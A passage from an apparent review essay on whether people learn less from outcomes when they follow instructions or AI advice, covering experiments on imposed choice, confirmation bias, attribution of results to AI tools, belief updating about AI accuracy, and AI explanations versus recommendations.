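Sidarus and colleagues explain the reduced learning differently depending on whether people agreed with the instruction. When people disagreed, they had to hold back the response they wanted to make, and their slower reactions suggest that this took effort. The researchers think this conflict made people learn less from the result. When people agreed, they reacted as fast as on free trials, so effort probably doesn't explain why they learned less. Instead, people may learn more from actions that come from their own intentions, or they may find choosing rewarding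 and expect better results from it.

The researchers also suggest that instructed results may have seemed less informative, since a win on the worse key could just be luck. But every result in this task was equally informative. A key that wins 75% of the time is three times as likely to produce a win as one that wins 25% of the time. A win therefore triples the odds that the key just pressed is the better one, and a loss divides them by three, regardless of who chose it. A perfect learner would have treated free and instructed trials alike, so these people made a mistake by treating them differently, but we can't tell from this which of their learning rates was closer to ideal.

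### Slower but more even-handed learning

A single learning rate for each kind of trial cannot show whether people learn differently from good and bad results. Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues tested this in four experiments with about a hundred people. According to the École normale supérieure's *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), people gave more weight to good results than to bad ones after free choices, but weighted both equally after imposed choices.

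Trials that also showed people the other symbol's result suggest that this was more than simple optimism about their own choices. Scientific American's *We Learn Faster When We Aren’t Told What Choices to Make* reports that after a free choice, people learned more when their own symbol won and when the one they had rejected would have lost. Both results confirmed that they had chosen well, so the researchers call this a choice-confirmation bias. It disappeared when the choice was imposed, but people also learned more slowly on those trials.

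This example uses invented learning rates to show how the difference could affect someone's beliefs. Suppose one symbol pays 60% of the time and the other 40%, and people see both results on every trial. On free trials, their learning rate is 0.4 for results that support their choice and 0.1 for results that count against it. On imposed trials, it is 0.2 for all results. The table shows where their beliefs settle on average.

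| | Believed payoff of the better symbol | Believed payoff of the worse symbol |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 60% | 40% |
| Person who keeps choosing the better symbol | 86% | 14% |
| Person who keeps choosing the worse symbol | 27% | 73% |
| Person who follows imposed choices | 60% | 40% |

Both people who choose for themselves become too sure that they chose well, and one of them is wrong about which symbol is better. The person who follows instructions forms her beliefs more slowly, but they end up accurate. So people don't simply learn less from choices they didn't make. They may be slower to notice when the world changes, like the baker whose rye stopped selling, but they may also be more willing to accept that an option is bad.

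The bias can still be useful. In the researchers' simulations, artificial decision-makers with the bias performed better and more consistently, probably because it stopped them from abandoning a good option after a few unlucky results. But Scientific American quotes Palminteri as saying that people couldn't adjust the bias to suit their environment. It persisted whether rewards were common or rare.

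In the earlier experiment, Sidarus and colleagues (including Palminteri and Chambon) did not test any model with separate learning rates for good and bad results. Some of the extra learning they found on free trials may therefore have been extra learning from good results.

A habit of repeating choices can also look like confirmation bias. If someone presses the left key again after a loss out of habit, a model that doesn't include habits will make it look as if she ignored the loss. Estimates of the bias therefore depend on how well the model separates habit from learning.

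*Social Learning as a Way to Overcome Choice-Induced Preferences* reports that people and rhesus macaques learn much more easily from someone else's error than from their own. It attributes most of the difference to the act of choosing, since the brain seems to represent watched and performed actions similarly. If that is right, people might learn more from watching an AI make a bad choice than from making the same choice themselves, as long as they pay attention and find out that it was bad.

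### Do people learn anything when told what to do?

Even so, people might not learn much about the effects of an action if they only carry out instructions. *Instructed Task Demands and Utilization of Action Effect Anticipation* describes experiments in which people pressed keys that produced tones. They learned which key produced which tone when they chose the keys freely, but showed no sign of learning this when a signal told them which key to press. But *Response selection difficulty modulates the behavioral impact of rapidly learnt action effects* found that people did learn the effects of their key presses even when cues told them which key to press every time. It concludes that this kind of learning doesn't require people to choose their actions.

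People may need to pay more attention to learn hidden rules. Haxhi, Woźniak and Wykowska (2026), in *The influence of sense of agency on learning structured regularities*, showed 174 people pairs of symbol strings. The two strings in each pair came from different artificial grammars (sets of rules for ordering symbols), and only strings from one grammar counted as correct. Half the people picked a string on every trial and then found out whether they were right. The other half watched the computer pick, and made their own picks on two trials after every eight they watched. The computer started by guessing and was right about 90% of the time by the end.

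People who always chose for themselves were more accurate overall, though the difference between the groups accounted for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. They were already ahead in the first block of 20 trials, and both groups then improved at a similar rate (p = 0.67 for the difference in improvement). If choosing made people learn faster throughout, the gap should have widened. Choosing may have helped them only at the start, or made them more attentive without affecting how fast they learned. The researchers also recruited the groups in alternating batches, so some of the difference could have existed beforehand.

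People who chose may have learned more because they had to commit to a guess, while those watching could just wait for the answer. Watchers who made no prediction would have had no prediction error to learn from. This explanation is more likely than Haxhi and colleagues' suggestion that people who chose could test their ideas by picking the more informative string. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect string, so the feedback identified both, whichever one the person or the computer picked.

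### Choice, prediction and memory

Zhang, van Lieshout and Bekkering (2026), in *Autonomy in learning*, tested more directly whether choice helps people learn because it makes them predict. They showed people the names of two objects, such as a ball and a frog, then a picture of one of them to remember. In some blocks people chose which object they wanted to see, and in others the computer told them which name to select. The picture always matched the selected name in half the blocks, and was equally likely to show either object in the rest.

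Afterwards, people said which pictures they had seen. The first experiment had 55 people and the second had 56. Because choosing takes time, the second also controlled how long people looked at the names. The table shows how often people recognised pictures they had seen, counting only the answers they were sure of.

| | Person chose | Computer chose |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, picture predictable | 86.3% | 75.6% |
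| First experiment, picture unpredictable | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| Second experiment, picture predictable | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| Second experiment, picture unpredictable | 81.1% | 73.6% |

Choosing improved people's memory even when they couldn't predict the picture, but it helped more when they could. When the computer chose, predictability made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing motivates people and also makes them expect a particular picture and prepare for it. Someone told by the computer to select "frog" could expect a frog too, but apparently benefits less from being able to.

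The evidence for an interaction between choice and predictability was only moderately strong in each experiment (p = 0.02 and 0.04). These results cover only the answers people were sure of. The researchers had planned to analyse all the answers, and they say doing so gave similar results. The bigger limitation is that the experiments tested memory for pictures, and someone can recognise a picture of a frog without knowing anything about what frogs do.

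### Brain responses to feedback

If people pay less attention to the results of imposed choices, it might be because they consider those results less useful. Giersiepen, Schütz-Bosbach and Kaiser (2024), in *My choice, my actions*, tested this using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Participants did a learning task with free choices, forced choices whose results were relevant to later actions, and forced choices whose results weren't.

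Feedback after free choices produced stronger midfrontal theta activity, a brain rhythm that researchers associate with monitoring one's performance, and a larger N100, an early brain response that can increase with attention. Both were stronger than after either kind of forced choice, so the difference didn't depend on whether the result was useful. In an earlier experiment with 30 people, Giersiepen and colleagues found the same increase in theta activity whether the feedback was good or bad.

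In the 2024 study, the reward positivity, a brain response that differs between good and bad results, also appeared only after free choices. People may still have taken the results of forced choices into account, since people can learn without producing a particular EEG signal, and Chambon's participants took both wins and losses into account after imposed choices. A stronger signal also doesn't necessarily mean more learning, let alone more accurate learning.

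The result raises a doubt about whether workers would learn from an AI's decisions if they knew they would need the knowledge later. In this experiment, even when the outcomes of choices people hadn't made were relevant to their later actions, those outcomes didn't have the same effect on the brain as the outcomes of their own choices. But the task was short and artificial, and an employee preparing to work without AI has much stronger reasons to pay attention.

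### The sense of agency in an automated cockpit

These researchers often explain their results through the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used a simulated aircraft and found that automation can weaken this feeling. When another plane got in the way, the person supervising the flight had to decide on a new heading, enter it and press a button to engage it. The autopilot took over more of this work at each of four levels of automation. A signal then showed whether the aircraft had avoided the other plane.

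Berberian and colleagues asked people to estimate the time between the button press and the signal. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they really are, which psychologists call intentional binding, so a longer estimate may indicate a weaker sense of agency. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* reports that these estimates grew longer as the autopilot took over more of the procedure. The researchers also asked people directly how much control they felt, and the answers were related to the time estimates.

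Time estimates are an imperfect measure of agency. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* (Kaiser, Buciuman and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on agency and emotion, points out that intentional binding also depends on attention and on how predictable the timing is. Someone with less to do in the cockpit may just be paying less attention to the button. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* therefore goes too far in concluding that automation changes how people perceive the causes of events.

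*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* found that operators' sense of control varied with how reliable their assistance system was. Two people who delegate the same steps may therefore feel different amounts of control if one has a more reliable system.

Some researchers think a weaker sense of agency makes it harder to take over when automation fails. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes this idea and mentions the Air France 447 accident, in which the crew could not regain control. But nobody measured that crew's sense of agency, and investigators gave more concrete reasons for the accident, including gaps in the crew's training.

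Berberian and colleagues didn't test what people learned about resolving conflicts between aircraft, so their result can't show that people learn less because they feel less in control. Haxhi and colleagues found that accuracy and the feeling of control were both higher in people who always chose for themselves. But those people also pressed keys and committed to guesses, either of which could have improved their accuracy regardless of how in control they felt.

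Kaiser and colleagues distinguish three things that experimenters change when they manipulate agency: whether a person carries out the action, whether she chooses it, and whether she can reliably produce the result she wants. Sidarus and colleagues took away only the choice, and people still pressed the keys themselves. An autopilot may take away both the choice and the action, while an AI adviser may leave a person both but still make her feel that the decision wasn't really hers. To show that this feeling affects learning, researchers would have to change the feeling without changing what the person does or sees.

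In *Choice seeking is motivated by the intrinsic need for personal control*, Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues made a task less controllable, so that people's choices no longer always led to the result they should have. In later choices, people took account of past rewards only when they could attribute the result to their own choice. This suggests that people may disregard useful information when they don't feel responsible for a result, though in this task they had also lost some real control.

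### Why an imposed choice is not the same as AI advice

The instructions in these experiments are not much like advice from AI. In the task that Sidarus and colleagues used, the instructed key was the better one only half of the time, so the instructions gave people no information about which key was better. People still had to follow them, because pressing the other key reduced their earnings. Someone who asks an AI system for advice usually has some reason to expect it to be right, and is free to ignore it.

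A good adviser changes a person's beliefs before she sees any result. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 75% chance that the left-hand key is better, and an arrow points to the right-hand one. If the arrow points at random, her estimate should not change. If it comes from an adviser who is correct 90% of the time, her estimate should drop to 25%. If she then presses the right-hand key and wins, it should drop further, to 10%. The advice has changed her estimate by 50 percentage points and the result by only 15. A researcher who looked only at her response to the result might conclude that she was learning slowly, even though she had already learned most of what she could from the advice.

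It is also unclear whether accepting advice feels like making a choice. If it does, people may develop a confirmation bias in favour of recommendations they have accepted, and dismiss evidence that the AI was wrong. If it feels more like following an instruction, they may learn more slowly from the result but judge it more fairly. We can't tell from the experiments on imposed choice which is more likely.

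The experiment by Sidarus and colleagues did include suggestions that people could ignore. Extra arrows on either side of the main one pointed left or right at random, and the researchers told people to disregard them. On free trials, people still chose the key the extra arrows pointed to 52.7% of the time, slightly more than chance. But the experiment found no strong evidence that they learned at a different rate when they followed these arrows than when they went against them. The experiment had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference, and they all knew the arrows were meaningless.

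People in these experiments also had good reasons to learn from imposed choices, because they saw every result within seconds and could use what they learned on the next free trial. Someone who delegates to an AI every day may see the results months later, if at all, and may never expect to decide alone. The experiments could underestimate how much less people learn when they use AI at work. They could also overestimate it, because an AI can explain its recommendation and the experiments only used an arrow to show people what to choose.

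Another difference is that people often choose to use AI, whereas in the laboratory they usually prefer to decide for themselves. When the free and imposed options paid equally well, Munuera and colleagues' participants chose the free option about 64% of the time. A second group had no preference only when the imposed option paid about 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the best free option. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, the published version of the study, adds that people sometimes earned slightly less by choosing for themselves. People may react differently to losing a choice they wanted than to handing over one they were glad to give up.

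When Scientific American asked Palminteri whether his results could help persuade people to wear masks during the pandemic, he said it was hard to extrapolate from his experiments to something so much messier. For a better test of AI advice, researchers could give one group an adviser of known accuracy whose recommendations they could refuse, give a second group random instructions, and let a third group choose alone. If all three groups then saw the same outcomes, researchers could compare what each group learned from them, after accounting for what the first group had already learned from the advice.

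## Does crediting or blaming the tool stop people learning from outcomes?

Someone who follows an AI's advice and sees the result can attribute it to the AI, her own judgement, the difficulty of the task or luck. According to the attribution hypothesis, people who attribute results to the AI stop learning about the task from them. This is a lasting problem only if people do attribute outcomes to the tool, revise their beliefs about the task less than they otherwise would, and continue to know less as a result. The experiments on imposed choices found slower learning when a computer chose, but they varied who made the choice, not what people thought had caused the result.

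### What people take credit for

People often credit themselves for success and blame something else for failure, which psychologists call self-attribution bias or self-serving bias. Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, studied this with a touchscreen game in which players had 800 milliseconds to hit a cartoon mole. In some periods players scored only if they hit the mole near its centre, and in others the game awarded points at random. The game switched between the two about every 28 turns without telling players, who had to say after each turn whether the result was due to skill or chance.

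The 51 people in the analysis said "skill" more often after a success than after a failure. But successes were almost as common in the random periods (50% of turns) as in the skill periods (56%). If someone started out thinking the two kinds of period were equally likely, one success should have raised their estimate of the chance that they were in a skill period only from 50% to 53%.

Okamoto and colleagues fitted a computational model to people's answers to find out where the bias came from. The fit suggested that people thought the scoring zone was almost twice as wide as it was. Someone who narrowly missed the zone would think she had hit it, so getting no points would look like bad luck. People also gave more weight to successes, but their mistake about the zone explained more of their behaviour. Blaming something else can therefore be an honest mistake about how well one did, as well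 as an excuse made up afterwards. Someone who overrates her own judgement might blame an AI for the same reason.

But if the game really awarded points at random, its results contained no information about where to aim, whereas an outcome that follows an AI's recommendation still provides information about the world, as the bakery example showed.

Ren (2026) measured attribution to an AI directly in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*. Ren randomly assigned 342 students at a Chinese university to three conditions. All answered 24 multiple-choice questions on reasoning, reading data and judging whether claims were credible. One group worked alone. The other two gave an initial answer, consulted ChatGPT, then gave a final answer. Before their final answer, students in one of these two groups also had to write down their own reason for it, which part of the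 AI's explanation had evidence behind it, and what would make them reject the recommendation.

After learning whether they were right, students rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much the result was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. Ren averaged the ratings for ability and effort into a score for internal causes, *I*, and those for AI advice and difficulty into a score for external causes, *E*. The index of self-serving bias was

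½[(*I* − *E* after correct answers) + (*E* − *I* after wrong answers)]

For example, a student who rated internal causes 0.5 points higher after correct answers and external causes 0.3 points higher after wrong ones would score 0.4. The highest possible score is 6.

| | No AI | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Confidence in final answers, out of 100 | 68.4 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
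| Wrong AI advice accepted | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |
| Self-serving bias index | – | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Both groups with ChatGPT tended to credit themselves for success and blame external causes for failure, but the tendency was weaker among students who had to reflect (*d* = 0.41). After wrong answers, students who didn't have to reflect also blamed the AI's advice 0.46 points more on the seven-point scale. The index has no equivalent for students without AI, because they had no AI to blame, so the experiment doesn't show that having an AI makes people more self-serving.

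Some of the extra blame may also have been fair. If the figures for accuracy and wrong advice are correct, about three quarters of the errors in the ordinary ChatGPT group matched a wrong recommendation from the AI, compared with about half in the reflection group, so the ordinary group had more reason to blame the AI. Ren's index doesn't separate accurate explanations of errors from self-serving ones.

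The published figures are also inconsistent. Ren reports that the final answers of the ordinary ChatGPT group matched the AI's recommendation 59% of the time. But the group also accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers and scored 72%. Since the AI was right 66% of the time, those results are possible only if the students matched it on at least 81% of questions. The reflection group's figures have a similar problem. This doesn't necessarily affect the attribution ratings, but it is a reason for caution about the whole study. The study also covers only one university and one session of about 43 minutes, so it is modest evidence that students sometimes blame an AI for their errors and weak evidence of how strongly people in general do so.

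### Taking credit for success and blaming the tool for failure

Both experiments fit only the half of the attribution hypothesis that concerns blame. The imaginary baker blamed her software when the rye didn't sell out and credited it when the rye did, whereas people in these experiments tended to take credit for success themselves.

The difference matters because giving less weight to every outcome slows learning, while giving less weight only to failures can make a belief permanently wrong. Suppose the baker counts every sell-out in full, as proof that she knows her customers, but blames the software for unsold loaves and gives those results a weight of *w*. If the true chance of selling out is *c*, her belief will settle on average where its upward and downward revisions balance, at

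*c*/[*c* + (1 − *c*)*w*]

After the supermarket opened next door, the true chance of the rye selling out was 20%. If *w* is 0.2, her belief will settle at about 56% and could stay there even if she runs the bakery for another ten years.

This calculation assumes that she learns less from a failure when she blames the software for it. Neither Ren nor Okamoto and colleagues tested whether blaming the software affects what people learn about a task, and Ren says that the experiment did not measure later learning.

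### Whether people learn from results they explain away

Results from the mole game hint that people can respond to an outcome even if they say it was random. Okamoto and colleagues found that people hit closer to the mole's centre on the turn after a failure than on the turn after a success, whether they had attributed the result to skill or to chance.

There may be another reason people hit closer to the centre after turns they called random. They were more likely to say "random" when the result didn't match how well they thought they had hit the mole, such as when they hit the centre and got no points. If people tend to have runs of accurate hits, their next hit would also be close to the centre even if they adjusted nothing. This can't explain why people also hit closer after failures they attributed to skill, but it makes the evidence from turns they attributed to chance less clear.

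People also kept track of the game despite their bias. Just after a switch between skill and chance, they identified the current period correctly less than 40% of the time, but their accuracy recovered within seven or eight turns. So a person can explain individual results in a biased way and still notice when the situation changes.

Okamoto and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people were more likely to revise their beliefs about their own abilities when they thought they had caused the result. As they came to rate their abilities more highly, they took more credit for wins and less blame for losses. This is the best support here for a link between attribution and belief revision, but it concerns beliefs about oneself rather than about a task.

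### Learning about the adviser and learning about the task

When a person follows advice, she can learn from the result about both the option she chose and the adviser. Pereg, Hertz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes*, used a card game to separate the two kinds of learning. On each turn, 153 people chose between two cards from a set of four, each with its own hidden chance of paying a dollar. A cartoon teacher controlled by the computer recommended one of the two cards. People saw the recommendation on 60% of turns, and on the rest the computer recorded it without showing it.

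People picked the same card as the teacher 66% of the time when they could see the recommendation and 48% when they couldn't. The effect of the advice is the 18-percentage-point difference, since people might have picked the same card anyway based on their own experience.

The best of the researchers' models combined what people had learned about each card, what they had learned about following this teacher, and a fixed tendency to follow advice. After each advised turn on which the person followed the teacher, the model updates two values:

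*C* ← *C* + *α*(*o* − *C*)

*T* ← *T* + *α*(*o* − *T*)

*C* is the value of the card and *T* is the value of following the teacher. As in the rule for the bakery, *o* is the outcome and *α* is the learning rate. When deciding whether to pick an advised card, people gave about 70% of the weight to *C* and 30% to *T*, then added a fixed bonus of about 0.2, which is large given that the values run from 0 to 1. People tended to follow advice even on their first turn with a new teacher.

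In this model, learning about the teacher does not reduce learning about the card. If both values start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.4, a one-dollar win raises both to 0.7, so a person can conclude from the same win that the teacher and the card are both good.

The advice and the card could also compete. In Rescorla and Wagner's original theory, all the cues present share a single prediction error. Suppose a person already expects advised cards to pay 80% of the time and knows nothing about this card, so the card adds nothing to her prediction. If it pays, the shared error is only 0.2, and the card's value rises by 0.08. Without the advice, the error would be 1 and the card's value would rise by 0.4. Psychologists call it blocking when what someone has already learned about one cue reduces what she learns about another. The attribution hypothesis predicts something similar, but blocking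 doesn't require her to think consciously about who deserves the credit.

Pereg and colleagues did not test a shared error of this kind. Their models use the same learning rate for a card whether or not the person sees advice, so the good fit of the best model isn't evidence that advice leaves learning about the task intact. They also tried a version in which people revise their view of the teacher less when the card's result was what they expected. It fitted better than the same model without this feature, but worse than the model with the fixed bonus. This suggests that people might learn less about an adviser when the result is what they expected from the card. For delegation, it matters more whether they learn less about the card when they can attribute the result to the adviser.

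Their data could help answer that. Advised and unadvised turns came in random order, so researchers could look at cards that had just paid on each kind of turn and compare how likely people were to pick them later without advice. They would need to account for the advice's influence on which card people picked. If advised wins had a weaker effect than unadvised wins on later unadvised choices, people would have learned less about the task from them.

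The size of the effects might differ for AI. When Pereg and colleagues replaced the teacher with a lottery wheel, showing the recommendation had a smaller influence on people's choices. An AI that explains itself fluently probably seems more like a teacher than a wheel does, but the experiment didn't include an AI.

### Learning how often an AI is right

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how people revise their beliefs about an AI after seeing it succeed or fail. In the experiment, 240 people did three tasks, with ten turns of each: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. On each turn, they either answered themselves or let a simulated AI answer. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the trips and 90% of the picture questions. After each turn, participants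 saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

Researchers can compare these revisions with Bayes' rule if they know how firmly a person holds her initial belief. Biswas and colleagues inferred this firmness by asking people at the start of each task what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. Suppose a woman gives the AI a 70% chance of being right, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten of its answers. Under the rule, a correct answer should raise her estimate to 72.7%, and a wrong one should lower it to 63.6%. On average, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as the rule implies (a slope of 0.52, where 1 would match it).

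People revised their beliefs more slowly than their initial answers implied they should. They also carried their impressions of the AI from one task to the next. For every ten points higher someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about three points higher at the start of the next, even though the AI's accuracy differed between the tasks.

Later the same year, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed these data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the reported belief changes were exactly zero. On turns where people did change their estimate, the slope was 0.95, almost what Bayes' rule prescribes. The average of about half therefore combined many turns with no reported change and fewer turns with changes of roughly the right size.

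An unchanged answer doesn't prove that someone learned nothing. Someone whose estimate rises from 70% to 72.7% but who rounds to the nearest ten will still report 70%. People might also have tired of moving the slider after every turn. And selecting only the turns where estimates changed makes the slope look better, so the slope of 0.95 doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention.

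Rounding probably isn't the whole explanation either, because small changes lost to rounding should eventually add up to one large enough to report. People who never changed an estimate in all 30 turns saw results just as surprising, on average, as those everyone else saw. By the end of a task, their estimates were off by about 30 percentage points, compared with 21 for people who had changed at least one.

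People changed their estimates of the AI on 33% of the turns they answered themselves and 30% of the turns they delegated. Delegating therefore had little to do with whether they reported learning about the AI, though they chose when to delegate. Neither figure measures learning about the task, and Biswas and colleagues did not test people afterwards on the three tasks without AI help.

AI advice can also change what someone believes about a particular case before they see any outcome. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people estimated from photographs the chance that each person pictured was over 21. An AI then told them whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and they could revise their estimate. On average, they moved it seven percentage points towards the AI's answer. They changed it most when they were confident and the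 AI disagreed, and hardly at all when they were confident and it agreed.

An experiment on attribution therefore needs an extra estimate between the advice and the outcome, to show what the outcome added.

### Would the gap in knowledge last?

If crediting an AI makes someone learn less, she might still catch up quickly once she has to decide for herself. Ten weeks after the supermarket opened, the baker who gave every result a weight of 0.2 still put the chance of a sell-out at 44%. If the software then breaks down and she starts counting every result in full, her normal learning rate of 0.3 brings her expected belief down to 24% after five more Fridays, close to the true 20%.

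The gap lasts only if something stops her from catching up. She might keep discounting results out of habit, or no longer see them. Some jobs also provide far fewer results to learn from. She sees five results in five Fridays, but a manager who appoints one director every three years would need 15 years to see as many.

None of these experiments tested whether attribution affected what people knew about a task days or weeks later. Pereg and colleagues brought people back the next day, but with new cards and teachers. Those most influenced by advice in the first session tended to be most influenced in the second (a correlation of about 0.73). This shows that following advice is a fairly stable tendency, at least over two days, but people who regularly follow advice can still learn from the results.

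Attribution could also have a lasting effect by changing how much people delegate. Biswas and colleagues found that people delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and, for a given belief about the AI, less when they were confident in themselves. If someone gives the AI credit for her successes, she may delegate more and lose practice, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model. If she instead shows the self-serving bias, crediting herself for successes and blaming the AI for failures, she will probably delegate less and get more practice, though she may also reject advice that would have helped her. It is therefore unclear whether biased attribution makes people more or less skilled in the long run.

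### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would give people the same advice and the same outcomes, vary what they think caused those outcomes, and then test their knowledge without AI. None of the experiments described here did all of this. Ren's experiment randomly assigned reflection questions, which changed how students explained their results. But the questions also made students spend about 18 seconds longer on each question and reject more bad advice. If those students had done better on a later test, the extra thinking could have been the reason.

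Researchers could avoid this problem with a simple learning task in which people learn which of two fertilisers works better for each of 20 unfamiliar plants. On each turn, a person would pick a fertiliser and estimate its chance of success, then see the AI's recommendation and give a new estimate. The computer would tell her whether it will use her pick or the AI's, then show how the plant would have grown with each fertiliser. Researchers would pay her only for her answers in a final test, so she would have the same reason to learn about every plant.

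The computer uses the AI's pick on four turns out of five for ten randomly selected plants, and her pick on four turns out of five for the other ten. The AI is equally accurate for both sets. When she and the AI pick the same fertiliser, the computer can truthfully name either of them as the cause without changing anything else she sees. When they disagree, she sees the results of both picks, so she gets the same information about the plant whichever pick is used. The announcement comes after she has made her pick, so she can't leave that turn's decision to the AI.

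To check that the announcements worked, the researchers would have to ask her from time to time how much of a result was due to her own judgement and how much to the AI. If her answers were the same for both sets of plants, the announcements wouldn't have changed attribution, and the experiment couldn't test the effects of attribution.

At the end, she would choose fertilisers for all 20 plants by herself. If crediting the AI reduces what people learn about the task, she should do worse on the plants for which the computer mostly used the AI's picks. If it affects only people's beliefs about themselves, she should do equally well on both sets but may feel less sure of her skill with the AI's plants. Her estimates during the task would also show whether she discounted successes and failures equally or mainly ignored the failures.

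An effect would be easier to find if the better fertiliser for a few plants changed halfway through, since discounting results does the most harm when the world changes. The researchers should also repeat the test a week later with different participants from the same experiment, so that the first test doesn't serve as practice for the second. They could then let people practise alone with feedback to see how quickly any gap closes.

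If the experiment compared two separate groups, it would need almost 400 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting an attribution effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found a total effect of that size after taking a chatbot away in their fraction experiment, and attribution could account for only part of it. Comparing each person's results on two sets of plants should require fewer people, because differences in general ability would largely cancel out.

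Asking everyone to make a pick before seeing the AI's advice keeps the comparison fair, but people who ask a chatbot for an answer often make no prediction of their own. Not making a prediction could still cause them to learn less, even if crediting the AI made no difference in the experiment.

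## When does AI advice improve a person's own understanding?

If people learn less from AI advice because they make no prediction of their own, it might help to have them decide before they see the AI's answer, or to give them the AI's information without its answer. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested both approaches in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, and only withholding the answer helped people learn.

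### Three experiments on nutrition

Each person answered 24 questions about which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Three questions covered each of eight facts, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. The first question tested what the person already knew. On the second, they got some kind of help or feedback, and the third tested what they had learned from it.

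In every experiment, participants answered questions about some facts without AI help. They then found out whether they were right, and in some cases also read a one-sentence explanation. For the remaining facts, they had help from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant, which differed between experiments. In the first (251 people), they saw a recommendation and an explanation before answering. In the second (268 people), they answered first, then saw both and could change their answer. In the third (221 people), they saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves. When they had this help, participants didn't find out whether they were right until the end of the test.

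The table shows average changes from the first question on each fact. Someone who goes from 50% right to 75% right scores 0.5, because they have made half of the possible improvement.

| | Change on the second question | Change on the third question (learning) |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: right or wrong only | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| First experiment: right or wrong, with explanation | 0.16 | 0.33 |
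| First experiment: AI recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Second experiment: right or wrong only | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Second experiment: right or wrong, with explanation | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Second experiment: own answer, then AI recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Third experiment: right or wrong only | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Third experiment: right or wrong, with explanation | 0.14 | 0.32 |
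| Third experiment: AI explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 |

People can get a positive score without learning anything, because this measure of change is biased upwards when they are right more than half the time. For example, someone who has a 70% chance of getting each of three questions right before, and still has a 70% chance on each of three questions after, will score about 0.12 on average. The fair comparison is therefore with people who were told only whether they were right.

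By that standard, the AI's recommendation and explanation together improved people's choices but taught them nothing measurable, even when they answered first. The explanation alone improved their choices just as clearly, and they learned about as much from it as from feedback with an explanation. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with 300 volunteers (their paper also gives the number as 270) and found the same pattern.

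### Why answering first was not enough

In the second experiment, people who made a prediction and then read an explanation learned nothing measurable. People who got feedback with an explanation also made a prediction before reading the explanation, but they learned much more. This casts doubt on the idea that people only need to make a prediction to learn.

One difference is that the feedback gave the correct answer, while the Meal Assistant gave an opinion that, according to the instructions, was right "most of the time but not always". People know they made a mistake if feedback contradicts their guess, but if a fallible adviser contradicts it, they can decide that the adviser is wrong, or switch to its answer without thinking about why. Gajos and Mamykina also suggest that people may pay less attention to information from an AI than from human experts. Their experiments can't distinguish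 between these explanations.

The third experiment suggests that people learn by using information to reach an answer. To benefit from reading that avocados are a significant source of fat, participants had to find the avocado and connect it to the question. They didn't find out straight away whether they were right, so they can't have learned by comparing their answers with the outcome. The idea came from research on navigation. Gajos and Mamykina describe a study by Dey and colleagues in which people found their way equally well with or without turn arrows, but learned more without them.

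These experiments have important limits. Each one used different participants, so nobody compared the explanation alone with the full recommendation in the same sample. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the others, so people in the third may simply have been more likely to read the explanation. The AI was always right, and the session typically took six minutes. Learning that avocados are fatty adds very little to someone's understanding of nutrition.

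People who enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, learned more when given only the explanation than people who didn't (0.39 compared with 0.26). Designs that make people think may therefore be most helpful to people who would have done so anyway.

### Letting a program choose the kind of help

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tried to match AI help to each participant and question. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person with particular goals and health problems. A program could give them no help, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

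The researchers first gave 142 people a random mix of these kinds of help. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward, to produce two policies for choosing the help. For the accuracy policy, the reward was a correct answer to the current question. For the learning policy, it was a correct answer, given without help, to a later question on the same topic. Each policy had separate rules for people with high and low need for cognition.

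In both experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who used the accuracy policy made better decisions than those who always got a recommendation with an explanation. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, got 75% right with the policy, compared with 59% on their own and 71% for the AI alone.

However, the program used information that no real system would have about which of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and it often withheld help on those questions. Buçinca and colleagues used this information as a stand-in for the AI's uncertainty and acknowledge that it is unrealistic. It also makes the 75% score less impressive, because people would have scored 88% if they had followed every correct recommendation and got 59% of the other questions right.

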